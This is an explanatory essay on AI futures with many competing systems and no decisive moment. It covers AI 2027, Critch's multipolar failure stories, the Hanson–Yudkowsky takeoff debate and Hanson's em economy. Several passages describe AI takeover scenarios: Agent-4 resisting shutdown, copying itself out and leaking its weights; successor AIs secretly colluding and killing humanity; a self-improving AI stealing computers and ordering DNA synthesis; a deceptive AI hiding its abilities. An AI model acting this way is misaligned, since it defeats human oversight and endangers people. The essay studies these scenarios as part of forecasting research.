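# AI futures with many competing systems and no decisive moment

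## What an AI future without a decisive moment is

An AI future without a decisive moment is one in which many AI systems, firms and governments change the world together, and no single event determines the outcome. Economists, engineers, AI safety researchers and novelists have all described such futures. Some would be pleasant to live in, and others end in human extinction. They get less attention than stories in which one company builds one very capable system and everything afterwards depends on what that company does. Most newcomers meet the subject through such a story, so it is the easier starting point.

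### The familiar plot

The story most people know is *AI 2027* (2025), by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, blogger Scott Alexander and colleagues. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode on the team's later work, say millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including the US vice president.

In the scenario AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that are good at AI research and uses each one to build the next. Its American rivals trail by three to nine months. China concentrates its AI work around a company called DeepCent and, in February 2027, steals one of OpenBrain's models. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human but is misaligned, meaning that training has left it with goals its makers did not intend. Safety researchers find signs of this, and in October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the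 press. A committee of company and government officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two months behind. The scenario has two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor that serves Agent-4. The successor makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 the system that replaces them both kills humanity with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. Researchers shut Agent-4 down and build systems whose reasoning they can read, and the committee ends up in control of a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee ever gives that power back.

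A decisive moment is one event or short period after which the outcome is settled. In AI 2027, two changed votes separate the endings. The vote does not completely settle the outcome, since in the race ending humans have their last plausible chance to keep control at the end of December 2027, but the whole period lasts less than three months. OpenBrain, the AI developer whose choices drive the plot, was invented to avoid singling out a real company, and its lead over its rivals is a starting assumption.

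The window is narrow because the story's takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, is fast. Writers call a takeoff fast if it lasts days to months and slow if it lasts years to decades. In *AI 2027*, a system that can replace the best human programmers arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence arrives that December. Progress is this quick because AI does the AI research. The March system lets OpenBrain improve its algorithms four times as fast as its human staff could alone, and Agent-4 raises that to about fifty times, by which point progress is limited more by computing power for experiments than by ideas. *AI 2027* describes this pace as roughly its median guess and says that progress might plausibly run up to five times slower or faster. At five times slower, that year of change would take about five years, which counts as a slow takeoff.

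### One power or many

Researchers borrow the terms "multipolar" and "unipolar" from international relations to describe how many actors hold power. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, calls a scenario multipolar if it contains several superpowers equipped with AI, and unipolar if it contains just one. The terms also apply easily to firms and AI systems, so a future is multipolar if many such actors hold power and unipolar if only one does.

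The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the vocabulary for how a world might become unipolar in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which has a chapter on "decisive strategic advantage". *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference page on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, defines the term as superiority "sufficient to allow an agent to achieve complete world domination". Whether an agent has such an advantage depends on its surroundings, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough to conquer anything today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because a dominant agent may have to be safe from every attack that others could launch, now or later. A state with a large nuclear arsenal, for example, can threaten to ruin its rivals without coming close to ruling them.

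Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses "singleton" for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain. It could be a world democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI, or a set of global norms strong enough to enforce themselves.

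An agent could have the means to dominate and choose not to use them, so an advantage does not always produce a singleton. Both endings of *AI 2027* reach a singleton or come very close to one. In the race ending, a single AI has no rival left. In the slowdown ending, the nations join a world government that has United Nations branding and that the United States plainly controls.

### Two separate matters

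Having many actors and having no decisive moment are separate conditions. A world of many powers can still end in a single afternoon, and in principle a single power could form so slowly that no date marks its arrival. Bostrom's terms make the two conditions easy to confuse, because if somebody can win a decisive strategic advantage, the day they win it looks like the decisive moment, and a unipolar world follows.

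Critch calls his example of the sudden multipolar ending a flash war. Two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons, and each promises to answer any attack with annihilation. A detection system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. Critch describes one version with automatic retaliation and another in which human officers have public orders to retaliate when the system reports an attack, and the result is the same. The war is a decisive moment, although neither country ever held a decisive strategic advantage.

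In his production web, by contrast, competition gradually leads automated firms to trade mainly with one another, until the resources that humans need run out. This happens without a vote or anyone seizing power.

| | An event or short period settles the outcome | No such event |
|---|---|---|
| **Unipolar** | *AI 2027*: a committee votes on whether the leading project keeps using its best system | Hard to fill; the nearest thing is a singleton in Bostrom's sense that forms by slow political integration |
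| **Multipolar** | Critch's flash war: one malfunction between two armed states | Critch's production web: automation spreads firm by firm, and humans die out |

The top right cell has little in it because writers who expect a single power usually want to explain how it beat everyone else, and the explanation tends to be an event. Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not, and points to the long historical trend towards larger units of social organisation, which would need no such event. Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 post that even a "soft" (slow) takeoff can lead to a decisive strategic advantage. His argument makes a slow takeoff compatible with a single power winning, but it does not by itself remove the decisive moment, which might come at the end of a longer race.

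*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a sequel to the 2025 scenario, helps test how much depends on the number of actors. Because several real companies were competing for the lead in early 2026, it replaces the single leader with three American companies that start 2027 within a month of one another. It also assumes that Agent-4 will resist being shut down. The plot still turns on a few sudden events. Two of the companies merge in October. The president orders the third to stop running Agent-4, then uses emergency powers to sell most of that company's computing power to the merged firm. On 5 November Agent-4, which has already copied itself out of the company's reach, leaks its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so any government with enough computers can run it. In about a month the number of serious players falls and then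 jumps. The story keeps the original's fast takeoff, and the authors think its arc depends more on the speed of takeoff than on the year it happens. That seems right, and it suggests that removing the single leading lab changes the plot little if everything important still happens within a few months.

### Neither safe nor slow

A future without a decisive moment can still be catastrophic, as the production web illustrates. In Critch's story, people eventually realise that the firms are working against human survival, but by then the facilities are too well defended, and too important to people's basic needs, for anyone to stop them. There must have been a last day on which stopping them was possible, as there is for any irreversible outcome, but nothing happened that day that anyone would have noticed. Critch also mentions a slow war in which each side reluctantly keeps building deadlier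 robots and the population dwindles until no one is left.

A future without a decisive moment can still unfold quickly. In Critch's "flash economy", a faster version of his production web, a company releases free software for automated bargaining, and developers use it to set up organisations that run themselves and trade in a digital currency. Five of these organisations exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 150 they have deals with almost every major company, and in the second year three of them begin to cover the planet with factories that build more factories, each taking about six hours to build. Humans end up where they do in the slow version. No vote, battle or breakthrough decides the outcome, and stopping any one organisation would have left the others running. The boundary is not sharp, though, and someone who reads "short period" loosely could call those two years a decisive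 moment.

In a milder scenario from the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, AI's promised transformation arrives "incrementally rather than as a sudden revolution", because each serious use needs customising, security review and staff training, and private money for ever larger projects dries up. Kokotajlo's own team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which sets out what the team thinks ought to happen. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China strike a verified deal, superintelligence is delayed until 2040, and the power of the technology spreads widely. Thomas Larsen, another team member, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the aim was to spread development over perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year", with several companies in several countries advancing side by side. Even in this slowdown, economic growth is "roughly doubling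 every year", according to Rodriguez and Cox.

The plan is hard to place in the table. It depends on one event, the deal, but the deal is meant to keep everything reversible, which is close to the opposite of settling the outcome. The plan belongs at the bottom right if the deal holds, but if the deal fails, its failure might turn out to be the decisive moment.

### Scenarios, forecasts and conditional forecasts

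These works make different kinds of claim about the future. A scenario is a worked-out possible course of events. *AI 2027* is one, and its team wrote it period by period up to an ending, then discarded that draft and did it again, with the help of about 25 tabletop exercises. A forecast is a claim with a probability attached, which can turn out right or wrong. When the scenario appeared, co-author Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was 2030, meaning he thought the chance of one by then was about even. A conditional forecast is a probability for one event given that another occurs. For example, the team estimated how soon superintelligence would follow if a superhuman coder appeared in March 2027. If none appears that month, those estimates can't be judged right or wrong.

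Readers often mistake the scenario in AI 2027 for a forecast. A note added later explains that 2027 was the authors' modal year, meaning the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. For example, if a forecaster gives 2027 a 15% chance, gives every other year less, and puts much of the remaining probability in the 2030s, then 2027 is the best single guess but still probably too early.

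In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland described a trade-off in which vague statements are more likely to be true, while detailed ones give people specific hypotheses to work with, even if any particular one is unlikely. The probability of a whole chain of events is the product of each event's probability given the events before it, so ten steps that each have an 80% chance all happen only about 11% of the time. A long scenario can therefore be good at nearly every step and still be wrong as a whole, which is a reason to grade its steps separately. People can start grading early if the scenario has dates, but Critch's production web begins with the word "Someday", and he declines to say how fast it would happen.

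### The positions

In a 2008 debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that one AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind, which he called "foom", while the economist Robin Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up together. Hanson later wrote *The Age of Em*, about a society of ems, which are working software copies of particular human brains. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks that general intelligence may come as a growing set of services that perform tasks, with no single agent behind them, which he calls comprehensive AI services (CAIS). Andrew Critch and the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* warn that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state by small steps, as AI takes over the work that gave them that influence. Optimists think that many competing systems can keep one another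 in check, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to help by speeding up defensive and decentralising technology, a programme he calls d/acc. Novelists explored some of these ideas early, writing about whole societies of artificial minds in which no one machine is the hero or the villain.

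## The 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate: one system pulls ahead, or the whole economy speeds up

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky used *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for, to debate which of these futures to expect. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, a live debate from 2011, and a long technical paper that Yudkowsky wrote afterwards. According to LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, they held the live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, and Hanson wrote another post on the subject in 2014.

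Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that people might get there either by writing the software directly or by copying human brains. They disagreed most about how likely it was that a single hand-written AI would go, without warning, from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

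Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected very rapid change. Hanson saw long-run history as a few steady growth rates separated by rare jumps, which came with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. If the pattern held, the next jump would take a few years at most, and world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, would then double every week to every month. Yudkowsky forecast a "fast, local increase in capability" over weeks or hours, and he remarked that most of his critics objected to "fast" while Hanson objected to "local".

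### UberTool

Hanson opened with a hypothetical business plan. A company called UberTool tells a venture capitalist that it has found a set of tools that are unusually good at improving one another. It plans to spend millions on repeated rounds of mutual improvement. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep the main gains to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It will stay hidden until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

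The closest real case Hanson knew of a team trying to pull ahead by improving its own tools was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking, and he then led a skilled team that built them. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It would be hard to design a better test of the plan, since Engelbart had picked the most powerful invention of the century and understood early what could be done with it. Yet his tools did not make his team radically productive, even at improving tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up.

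Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved him. Most tools need a few key insights and then thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users, and a closed project cuts itself off from that community. Hanson made the same point about cities in a 2010 post. Land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organised, and nobody fully understands how that works. Yet nobody fears that a genius will discover the deep theory of cities, build a perfect one and buy up the world, because a good city mostly comes from getting many details right, and Hanson thought the same was true of minds.

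Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far a winner gets ahead of everyone else. The gap grows if past wins help a competitor win again, or if quality depends on a few big design choices. It shrinks if competitors buy inputs from one another, share standards, or can see what the others are doing. The first form of life on Earth apparently eliminated every rival. Farming and industry spread much more evenly, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky accepted all fifteen factors and added some of his own, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought recursivity and the advantage of past wins explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't.

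### An engine that rebuilds itself

Yudkowsky's argument starts from a distinction between the thing that does the improving and the things it improves. For most of the history of life the improver was natural selection, and then it was the human brain. Both produced better and better products while hardly changing themselves. Writing and science helped people think, but the first person to learn the scientific method still had the same kind of brain as a Stone Age farmer. An AI that can rewrite its own code would differ from both because it would also be improving the improver.

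Yudkowsky explained the difference with bonds. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and spends the interest. His total earnings now grow slightly faster, but still linearly. If he reinvests the interest, they grow exponentially. Without reinvestment, progress depends on the time elapsed, y = f(t). With it, the speed of progress depends on how much progress there has already been, dy/dt = f(y). Yudkowsky compared Engelbart's tools to bonds with a very low interest rate, because they made him only a little better at making tools and the gain soon ran out.

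Yudkowsky applied the idea to Moore's Law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles about every 18 months. He guessed that if engineers at the chipmaker Intel had received computers from ten years in the future, the doubling time would have dropped only to perhaps 17 months, because their computers were not what held them back. If the engineers were themselves software running on their own chips, however, they would think twice as fast after each doubling. The first doubling would take 18 months, the second nine and the third four and a half, so infinitely many doublings would fit inside three years. Physical limits would stop this long before infinity, and Yudkowsky did not think the scenario realistic. He also thought it left out the interesting part, which was minds that are better designed rather than just faster. Four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one human, although their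 brains together are about the size of a human brain.

Yudkowsky thought that once a system's improvements make it better at improving itself, small differences in the returns grow very large, so progress should either stall or explode. A gentle takeoff would need returns that diminish at exactly the right rate, which he compared to flying through a keyhole. One of his examples of stalling was a compiler (a program that translates code for the machine), which can optimise itself once, run perhaps 50% faster, and gain nothing from a second pass. Another was Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, which improved some of its own rules of thumb and then stopped making progress.

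Yudkowsky also had reasons to expect an intelligence explosion. Evolution did not need ten times as long for each further step towards the human brain, which suggests that better minds do not get rapidly harder to find, at least up to our level. An AI that took over poorly defended computers on the internet might also have 5,000 times its old hardware in five minutes, while our ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold.

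The evolutionary evidence is weaker than it looks. Hanson replied that one fourfold difference in brain size was far from enough to show that returns do not diminish. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2013), agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would come gradually and from many places, but he doubted that one would come at all, because self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off. Yudkowsky had already accepted that there must be a ceiling, but he argued that nothing puts it near human ability, so an AI could leave us far behind before it levels off.

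### The arithmetic of reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the dispute as a question about a single number, k, the return on reinvestment. If an AI makes one unit of improvement to itself, and this lets it find k more units, those lead to k² more, then k³, and so on. The total, 1 + k + k² + k³ + …, equals 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1, so the AI ends up with 2 units when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. At k = 1, every round adds another full unit and the total grows without limit. Above 1, each round is bigger than the last.

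Yudkowsky borrowed k from nuclear physics, where it stands for the number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first man-made chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until they shut it down 28 minutes later. Growth was that slow only because a few of the neutrons came from atoms that took time to break down. If k had been 1.0006 without counting those delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So k determines whether growth continues, while its speed depends on how long each round takes. He added that he was not arguing that minds behave like uranium.

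In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky sketched three scenarios. If k is below 1, the result is a "fizzle", in which better AI is possible but not worth the money, and life goes on much as before. If k is slightly above 1, the result is a "combustion", in which AI gradually raises world growth and no single system contributes more than a small part of the progress. If k is well above 1 and rounds of improvement are quick, the first system to cross the threshold undergoes an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky roughly attributed the combustion view to Hanson, who had not confirmed that the description was fair.

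The value of k alone is not enough to distinguish the two men's positions, however, because k could be high for the world and low for any one project. Suppose, using invented figures, that each unit of improvement makes possible 1.2 more, but 40% of those arise outside the project that made the first one, at rivals who copied the idea, at suppliers, or at customers who found a new use for it. Inside the project the return is 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72. A project that relied only on its own discoveries would turn one unit into 1/(1 − 0.72), or about 3.6 units, and stop. Across the whole economy the return is still 1.2, so after twenty rounds there are about 225 units and growth is speeding up. The economy takes off although no project could do so alone, and the projects grow together because each benefits from the others' improvements.

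In general, a project can take off by itself if k × (1 − leak) is at least 1. With k at 1.2, it must keep about 83% of the gains that follow from its work. With k at 2, it needs to keep only half. Yudkowsky could therefore be right because the return is high or because the leak is low, while Hanson needs the return to be modest compared with the amount of sharing.

The illustration simplifies by counting a leak as a loss, although a project whose idea gets copied still has the idea. If copying were the only kind of leak, the project would keep its full return of 1.2 and take off, but so would everybody who copied it, and no lead would open up. The model also suggests that a project could raise its return to 1.2 by keeping its work secret. That was UberTool's plan, and the lesson Hanson drew from Engelbart was that it fails. If outsiders make their improvements because they use the tool in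 ways the project never would, secrecy prevents those improvements from being made at all.

### Would improvements stay put?

Much depends on how easily one AI can use what another has learned, as both debaters recognized. Yudkowsky thought this would be very hard. He argued that if two AIs see an apple and each forms its own concept of it, whatever they then learn about apples is in effect recorded in two different languages. This happens even if they run the same code, and the problem is much worse if their designs differ. He noted that AI researchers in 2008 shared databases of chess games, but nobody bought ready-made knowledge to plug into a new program, because it was easier to relearn everything from examples. Only a few algorithms had come into general use. He also thought an AI could modify its own code far more easily than it could sell the modification to an AI built on different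 code.

He also thought it would be hard to build narrow AIs that could together do everything a human does, because human skill in one field draws on abilities that serve every field. He compared a machine that could do human-level biology research without general ability to an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs.

Hanson answered that Yudkowsky was looking at the wrong stage. New technologies, he said, start out in many styles, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then converge on a standard, which leaves people who hold out for odd designs on the margins. He thought AI researchers in 2008 shared little because they were visionaries who wanted to write papers, and that commercial developers have much better reasons to be compatible. He also thought intelligence depended on a huge stock of knowledge, which no one builds alone. His example was Cyc, Lenat's later project,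 whose staff were writing common sense into a database by hand. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless and its knowledge fake.

Neither of them could settle this by observation. Yudkowsky described the AI of the time more accurately, but Hanson had better evidence of how industries change as they mature. Yudkowsky accepted that advanced AIs might learn to trade improvements to their own code, but he thought that any AIs clever enough to do so would also be clever enough to do AI research, and the intelligence explosion would already be under way.

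### Two ways of learning from the past

Much of the debate was about method. Hanson wanted to use ideas that had already worked on ordinary cases. Economists had spent decades testing their theories of growth against data, while Yudkowsky's ideas about "optimization" were his own and had not been tested in a similar way. Because new theories are easy to invent, Hanson advised testing them on familiar cases before applying them to a distant future we know little about.

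Yudkowsky replied that past data often fit more than one theory. For example, Moore's Law held for decades, but chips could have been improving with calendar time or with the time their designers spent thinking. We can't distinguish these theories by measurement while all the designers are human. Their predictions differ completely once the designers run a million times faster, and then we have to rely on what we know about causes. He claimed only that progress would speed up, and did not think he could say by how much.

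This seems right about Moore's Law, and it also weakens Hanson's projection, which rests on only a few transitions. Hanson acknowledged this, putting the chance that the series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. But the fact that a trend could break does not show that the break will happen inside a single project. The economic evidence bears most directly on that question, where Yudkowsky's reasoning about causes has the least support.

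### What each side predicts

| | One system pulls ahead | The whole economy speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Looks ordinary, then one system jumps ahead in hours or weeks | Total output doubles faster and faster as the new growth mode takes hold |
| Sharing | Rival designs exchange little, so gains stay where they arise | Developers settle on standards and trade skills |
| Abilities | One AI masters AI research and then nearly everything else | Many AIs each excel at something, and only the group can do it all |
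| Gap between first and second | Quickly becomes too large to close | Stays moderate, as it does between firms in one industry |
| Warning | Possibly none | Visible in growth figures and prices |

Yudkowsky also listed three outcomes that he thought should not happen. The first was a crude self-improving AI climbing from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stopping. The second was an AI that its programmers push to human level and beyond continuing to improve smoothly, without ever understanding its own design and undergoing an intelligence explosion. The third was a large population of specialised AIs trading knowledge and growing together, which was how he understood Hanson's view. He considered it possible, but less likely, that programmers would bring an AI smoothly up to average human ability without its improving itself, and said this would count somewhat against his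 view.

As Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying, which Hanson had expected to come first, and the researcher Paul Christiano has taken over the gradualist case. Christiano makes a testable prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, because a slightly worse version of any remarkable machine usually exists first and is already useful. Yudkowsky objected that regulation could keep useful AI out of the economy until it was too late to matter, and that a deceptive AI might hide its abilities. If so, economic growth could look ordinary right up to the disaster.

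### A hero or a growth rate

Each man's unit of analysis largely determines what kind of story his future makes. Yudkowsky's unit was a mind. In the 2013 paper, the exploding AI rewrites itself, rents or steals computers, works out how proteins fold, and emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which return the finished product in 72 hours. It then uses these products to build molecular factories. This story has a main character with a plan, and a climax. The people who built the AI matter enormously because their choices determine its goals. *AI 2027* has the same structure, with a company as the builder.

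Hanson's unit of analysis was the economy, which has no plans of its own. Change appears in doubling times, prices, and the shares of output that go to different groups. A story set in this future can still focus on particular people, but none of them can settle the outcome, and removing any of them would change little. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that a gradual takeoff offers many chances to influence events but "no real locus of control", so it makes sense to work on governments and companies. In a sudden takeoff, whoever has the first AI controls the process, so the technical problems need to be solved in advance.

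Even if AIs traded improvements freely, Yudkowsky argued, human brains could not install them, so humans would be like a country where nobody can invest or adopt new technology. They also could not count on finding work, because an AI that thinks thousands of times faster would not spend the equivalent of a year explaining a task to someone who would probably get it wrong. The human share of the economy could then shrink towards nothing while total output soared.

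### Whether many powers could last

Someone might accept Hanson's picture of the transition and still think one power wins in the end. Yudkowsky described three kinds of technological landscape. In a smooth one, nobody gets far ahead even if everyone keeps secrets. In a steeper one, competitors who share their advances stay level, but one who hoards them can pull away by compounding its gains. The third kind has cliffs, where even a faithful trading partner may one day make a discovery that lets it take over. He placed molecular manufacturing in the second kind and AI in the third. An AI without human-friendly goals that reached such a point would compare the payoffs, say 10 for trading and 1,000 for taking everything, and would take everything.

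Yudkowsky also thought a lasting world of many competing powers would be a bad outcome. He argued that independent powers able to attack one another must spend heavily on defence, and that if nobody enforces property rights in space, they will race to burn through its resources. In his view, a world can reliably prevent slavery only if it has some way of controlling what its members do. He said that if minds improved too slowly for a takeover, he would want copied humans to set up a central constitution under majority vote.

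Bostrom took up the question in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, which is about worlds where no one wins during the transition to machine intelligence. He argued that a singleton could still form afterwards if a second technological jump gave someone a decisive lead, if groups of copied minds with a common purpose outgrew everyone else, or if the powers united by treaty.

Hanson argued in 2008 that expecting a winner-take-all contest helps to cause one. If each side believes the other is bent on total victory, both stop cooperating, and this can turn competition over any technology into a war. People who say AI is different therefore need an argument that does not depend on everybody already believing it, and he did not think Yudkowsky had supplied one. He argued that most conflict in modern societies takes place within systems of peace and property, where winners seldom do the losers much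 harm, and that competitors can also buy shares in each other. He liked the board game *Imperial*, in which players are bankers financing the great powers of the First World War, and a banker whose country is threatened may find it cheaper to buy control of the attacker than to fight. He did not rule out a singleton on principle. He said he would fight if he knew he was in a total war, and he agreed it was not obvious that people would reject a singleton if they could choose which kind.

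The claim that a period of many powers must end rests on simple probability. If, for illustration, the chance of a singleton forming is 2% each year, and singletons never break up, the chance that one has formed reaches 50% after about 34 years and approaches certainty in the long run. Both assumptions are open to dispute. Institutions might lower the yearly chance over time, and if it halved every year, the chance of a singleton ever forming would stay below 4%. Hanson in effect replies that trade and law can do this, and Yudkowsky that technology will sooner or later produce a jump too abrupt for them to contain.

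James Miller, an economist who took part in the debate, suggested that the two views might not conflict. Hanson was describing the time after people learn to copy brains, and Yudkowsky the time after an intelligence explosion, so both could be right if a long gap lay between the two periods. How long the gap must be depends on the growth rate. If the economy doubles every month, it doubles 24 times in two years, and output grows almost 17-million-fold.

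## Emulation economies: Hanson's description of a society of copied minds

Hanson had been writing for years about the period Miller described, after people learn to copy brains and before anything stranger arrives. He covered it in a magazine article, *If Uploads Come First* (1994), and a long book, *The Age of Em* (2016). Hanson assumes one technology, the em or copied brain, and uses textbook economics and results from other fields to predict how people would live with it, mainly once it is common and life has settled. He explains that life mostly through wages, rents and the price of computers, and neither work follows a leading laboratory or a battle for control.

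### What it takes to make an em

Making an em requires a scan of a particular brain's cells and the connections between them, models of how each kind of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and computers cheap enough to run a model of the whole brain. If the cell models are good enough, the computer responds to the world as the original person would, with the same memories, skills and moods. Nobody has to know how the brain thinks. Hanson compares the process to moving a program to a new type of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, as long as they understand the language it is written in.

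Hanson thought this might happen within about a century. He assumes that other kinds of AI will then be less than halfway to human ability, so employers will still want human-like workers. He also assumes that nobody will understand brains well enough to redesign them, beyond a limited set of "tweaks". Ems therefore stay recognisably human, and Hanson thinks he can say so much about them because economists and psychologists know far more about people than about minds an engineer might invent.

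### The next growth era

Hanson expects ems to cause the next jump in the series of growth rates he had cited against Yudkowsky. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. Three periods of steady growth fit the estimates well, and Hanson added the growth of animal brains as an earlier one. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, credits him as the first to study output, rather than population, over such a long time.

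| What grew | Doubling time | When it began to dominate | Speed compared with the previous era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145 times |

If the next jump is as large as one of these, the doubling time falls from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson's curve for industry is heading towards a doubling time of 6.3 years. He put the actual doubling time at about 15 years, because in his model the change from farming to industry is gradual and was still unfinished.

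The evidence is much weaker than a forecast in weeks suggests. Hanson had only two population estimates for everything before 10,000 BC. For most of history he relied on output figures that the economic historian Brad De Long had calculated from population, on the grounds that income per person hardly changed. Hanson also tried a simpler model that adds up four growth curves. It fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7% for his preferred model, but it puts the next doubling time anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years. When Hanson gave both models only the data up to 1900, the simpler one predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model predicted 22-fold, mainly because it mistimed the industrial transition. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* raises the more basic doubt that the record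 might show one continuous acceleration, with no separate eras.

Hanson's short paper *Brain emulation economies* (2015) offers a reason why ems should cause the next jump in growth, which the pattern in past growth rates does not. Foragers could easily have more children, but they ran short of food sources. Farmers ran short of good land. Industry can produce machines quickly but not skilled workers, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. Ems would remove that limit, because factories could make the computers that ems run on as fast as they make other machines.

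In a textbook formula, output equals K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is the stock of machines and L the number of workers. Doubling the machines alone raises output by 26%, but doubling both doubles it. If workers can be copied quickly, growth depends mostly on how fast factories can reproduce themselves. Hanson estimates that today's machine shops could reproduce their own machines in one to three months, and he uses a doubling time of one month in the rest of the book.

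Caplan, who had sided with Hanson against Yudkowsky, called monthly doubling the book's craziest claim. He wrote on Econlib (2016) that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. Zoning rules could slow construction, natural resources could run short, and humans would have to do, at human speed, any crucial task that ems did badly. Hanson answered that people could have said the same before farming or industry, and that such obstacles delay a new era without preventing it. In a Bet On It post titled *The Age of Em*, Caplan replied that monthly doubling means overcoming new obstacles faster and faster, and put the chance of it, given ems, at one in a million at most. Hanson's mechanism is a good reason to expect faster growth than today's, but it gives much weaker support for monthly doubling, which assumes that nothing outside the factories slows growth.

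### Why wages fall to the cost of a computer

Hanson's central result, that copying drives wages down to a minimum, doesn't depend on any growth rate. In the 1994 article he imagines an em who works as a contract lawyer and has no particular wish for company. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if she thinks the copy would have a life worth living, which means its wages must cover some minimum standard. If wages are well above that minimum, no gift is needed, because the copy can borrow the price of its own computer and repay the loan. The same reasoning applies to each further copy until wages fall to the minimum.

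As an invented example, suppose clients spend a fixed $100 billion a year on contract law, divided equally among a million human lawyers who earn $100,000 each. Suppose also that an em costs $10,000 a year to run, including repayments on the loan that created it. The first em lawyer earns about $90,000 a year more than she costs, so making a copy is very profitable. At two million lawyers the wage is $50,000, and copying is still profitable. At four million it is $25,000, and any human who needs $30,000 to live on has left the profession. Copying stops being profitable when the wage reaches $10,000, at which point there are ten million lawyers, all of them ems.

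If clients' spending responded differently to price, the number of lawyers would change, but the final wage would not. The wage could change if lawyers were unwilling to work for so little. Suppose the first em refuses to let anyone copy her for less than $20,000. Investors stop copying her at five million copies. If an equally good lawyer accepts $10,000, investors go on copying him, the wage falls below her limit, and her copies must either take less or give up the work. So the wage falls even if only a few people are willing to work for that little, provided there are too many of them to agree to keep wages up. Investors would look for such people from the start, since they are the most likely to repay their loans.

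Better technology doesn't raise this wage. If the cost of running an em halves to $5,000, there is room for twenty million lawyers earning $5,000 each. Hanson's book gives a looser version of the result, in which almost all wages fall to within about four times the cost of renting the hardware. He thinks this needs only about a thousand scanned humans competing for jobs and a thousand useful tweaks. Most humans before the industrial era, and nearly all animals, have lived close to subsistence in this sense.

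Hanson points out that poor ems need not go hungry, fall ill or live in dirt, and can spend their free time in beautiful virtual surroundings. They would have little free time, though, because he expects them to work perhaps twelve hours of each day they experience. Caplan objected that no parent would feel better about a child's future on hearing that almost every animal had lived the same way.

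Governments could keep wages up by restricting copying, but Hanson thinks this would take strong worldwide coordination and extensive surveillance. If one country allowed copying, the ems there could do the work instead. He also advises against bans because computers would keep improving in the meantime, making a delayed transition more sudden and giving the first few people scanned a bigger head start.

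### Clans, spurs and crowded cities

Employers who could copy anyone would copy the best workers, so Hanson expects most wages to go to about a thousand "clans", each made up of all the copies of one original person and known by a single name, such as "John". Typical emulated minds would be about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions. Clan members would trust one another more than family members do now, so clans would borrow money, negotiate with employers, accept legal responsibility and vote as groups.

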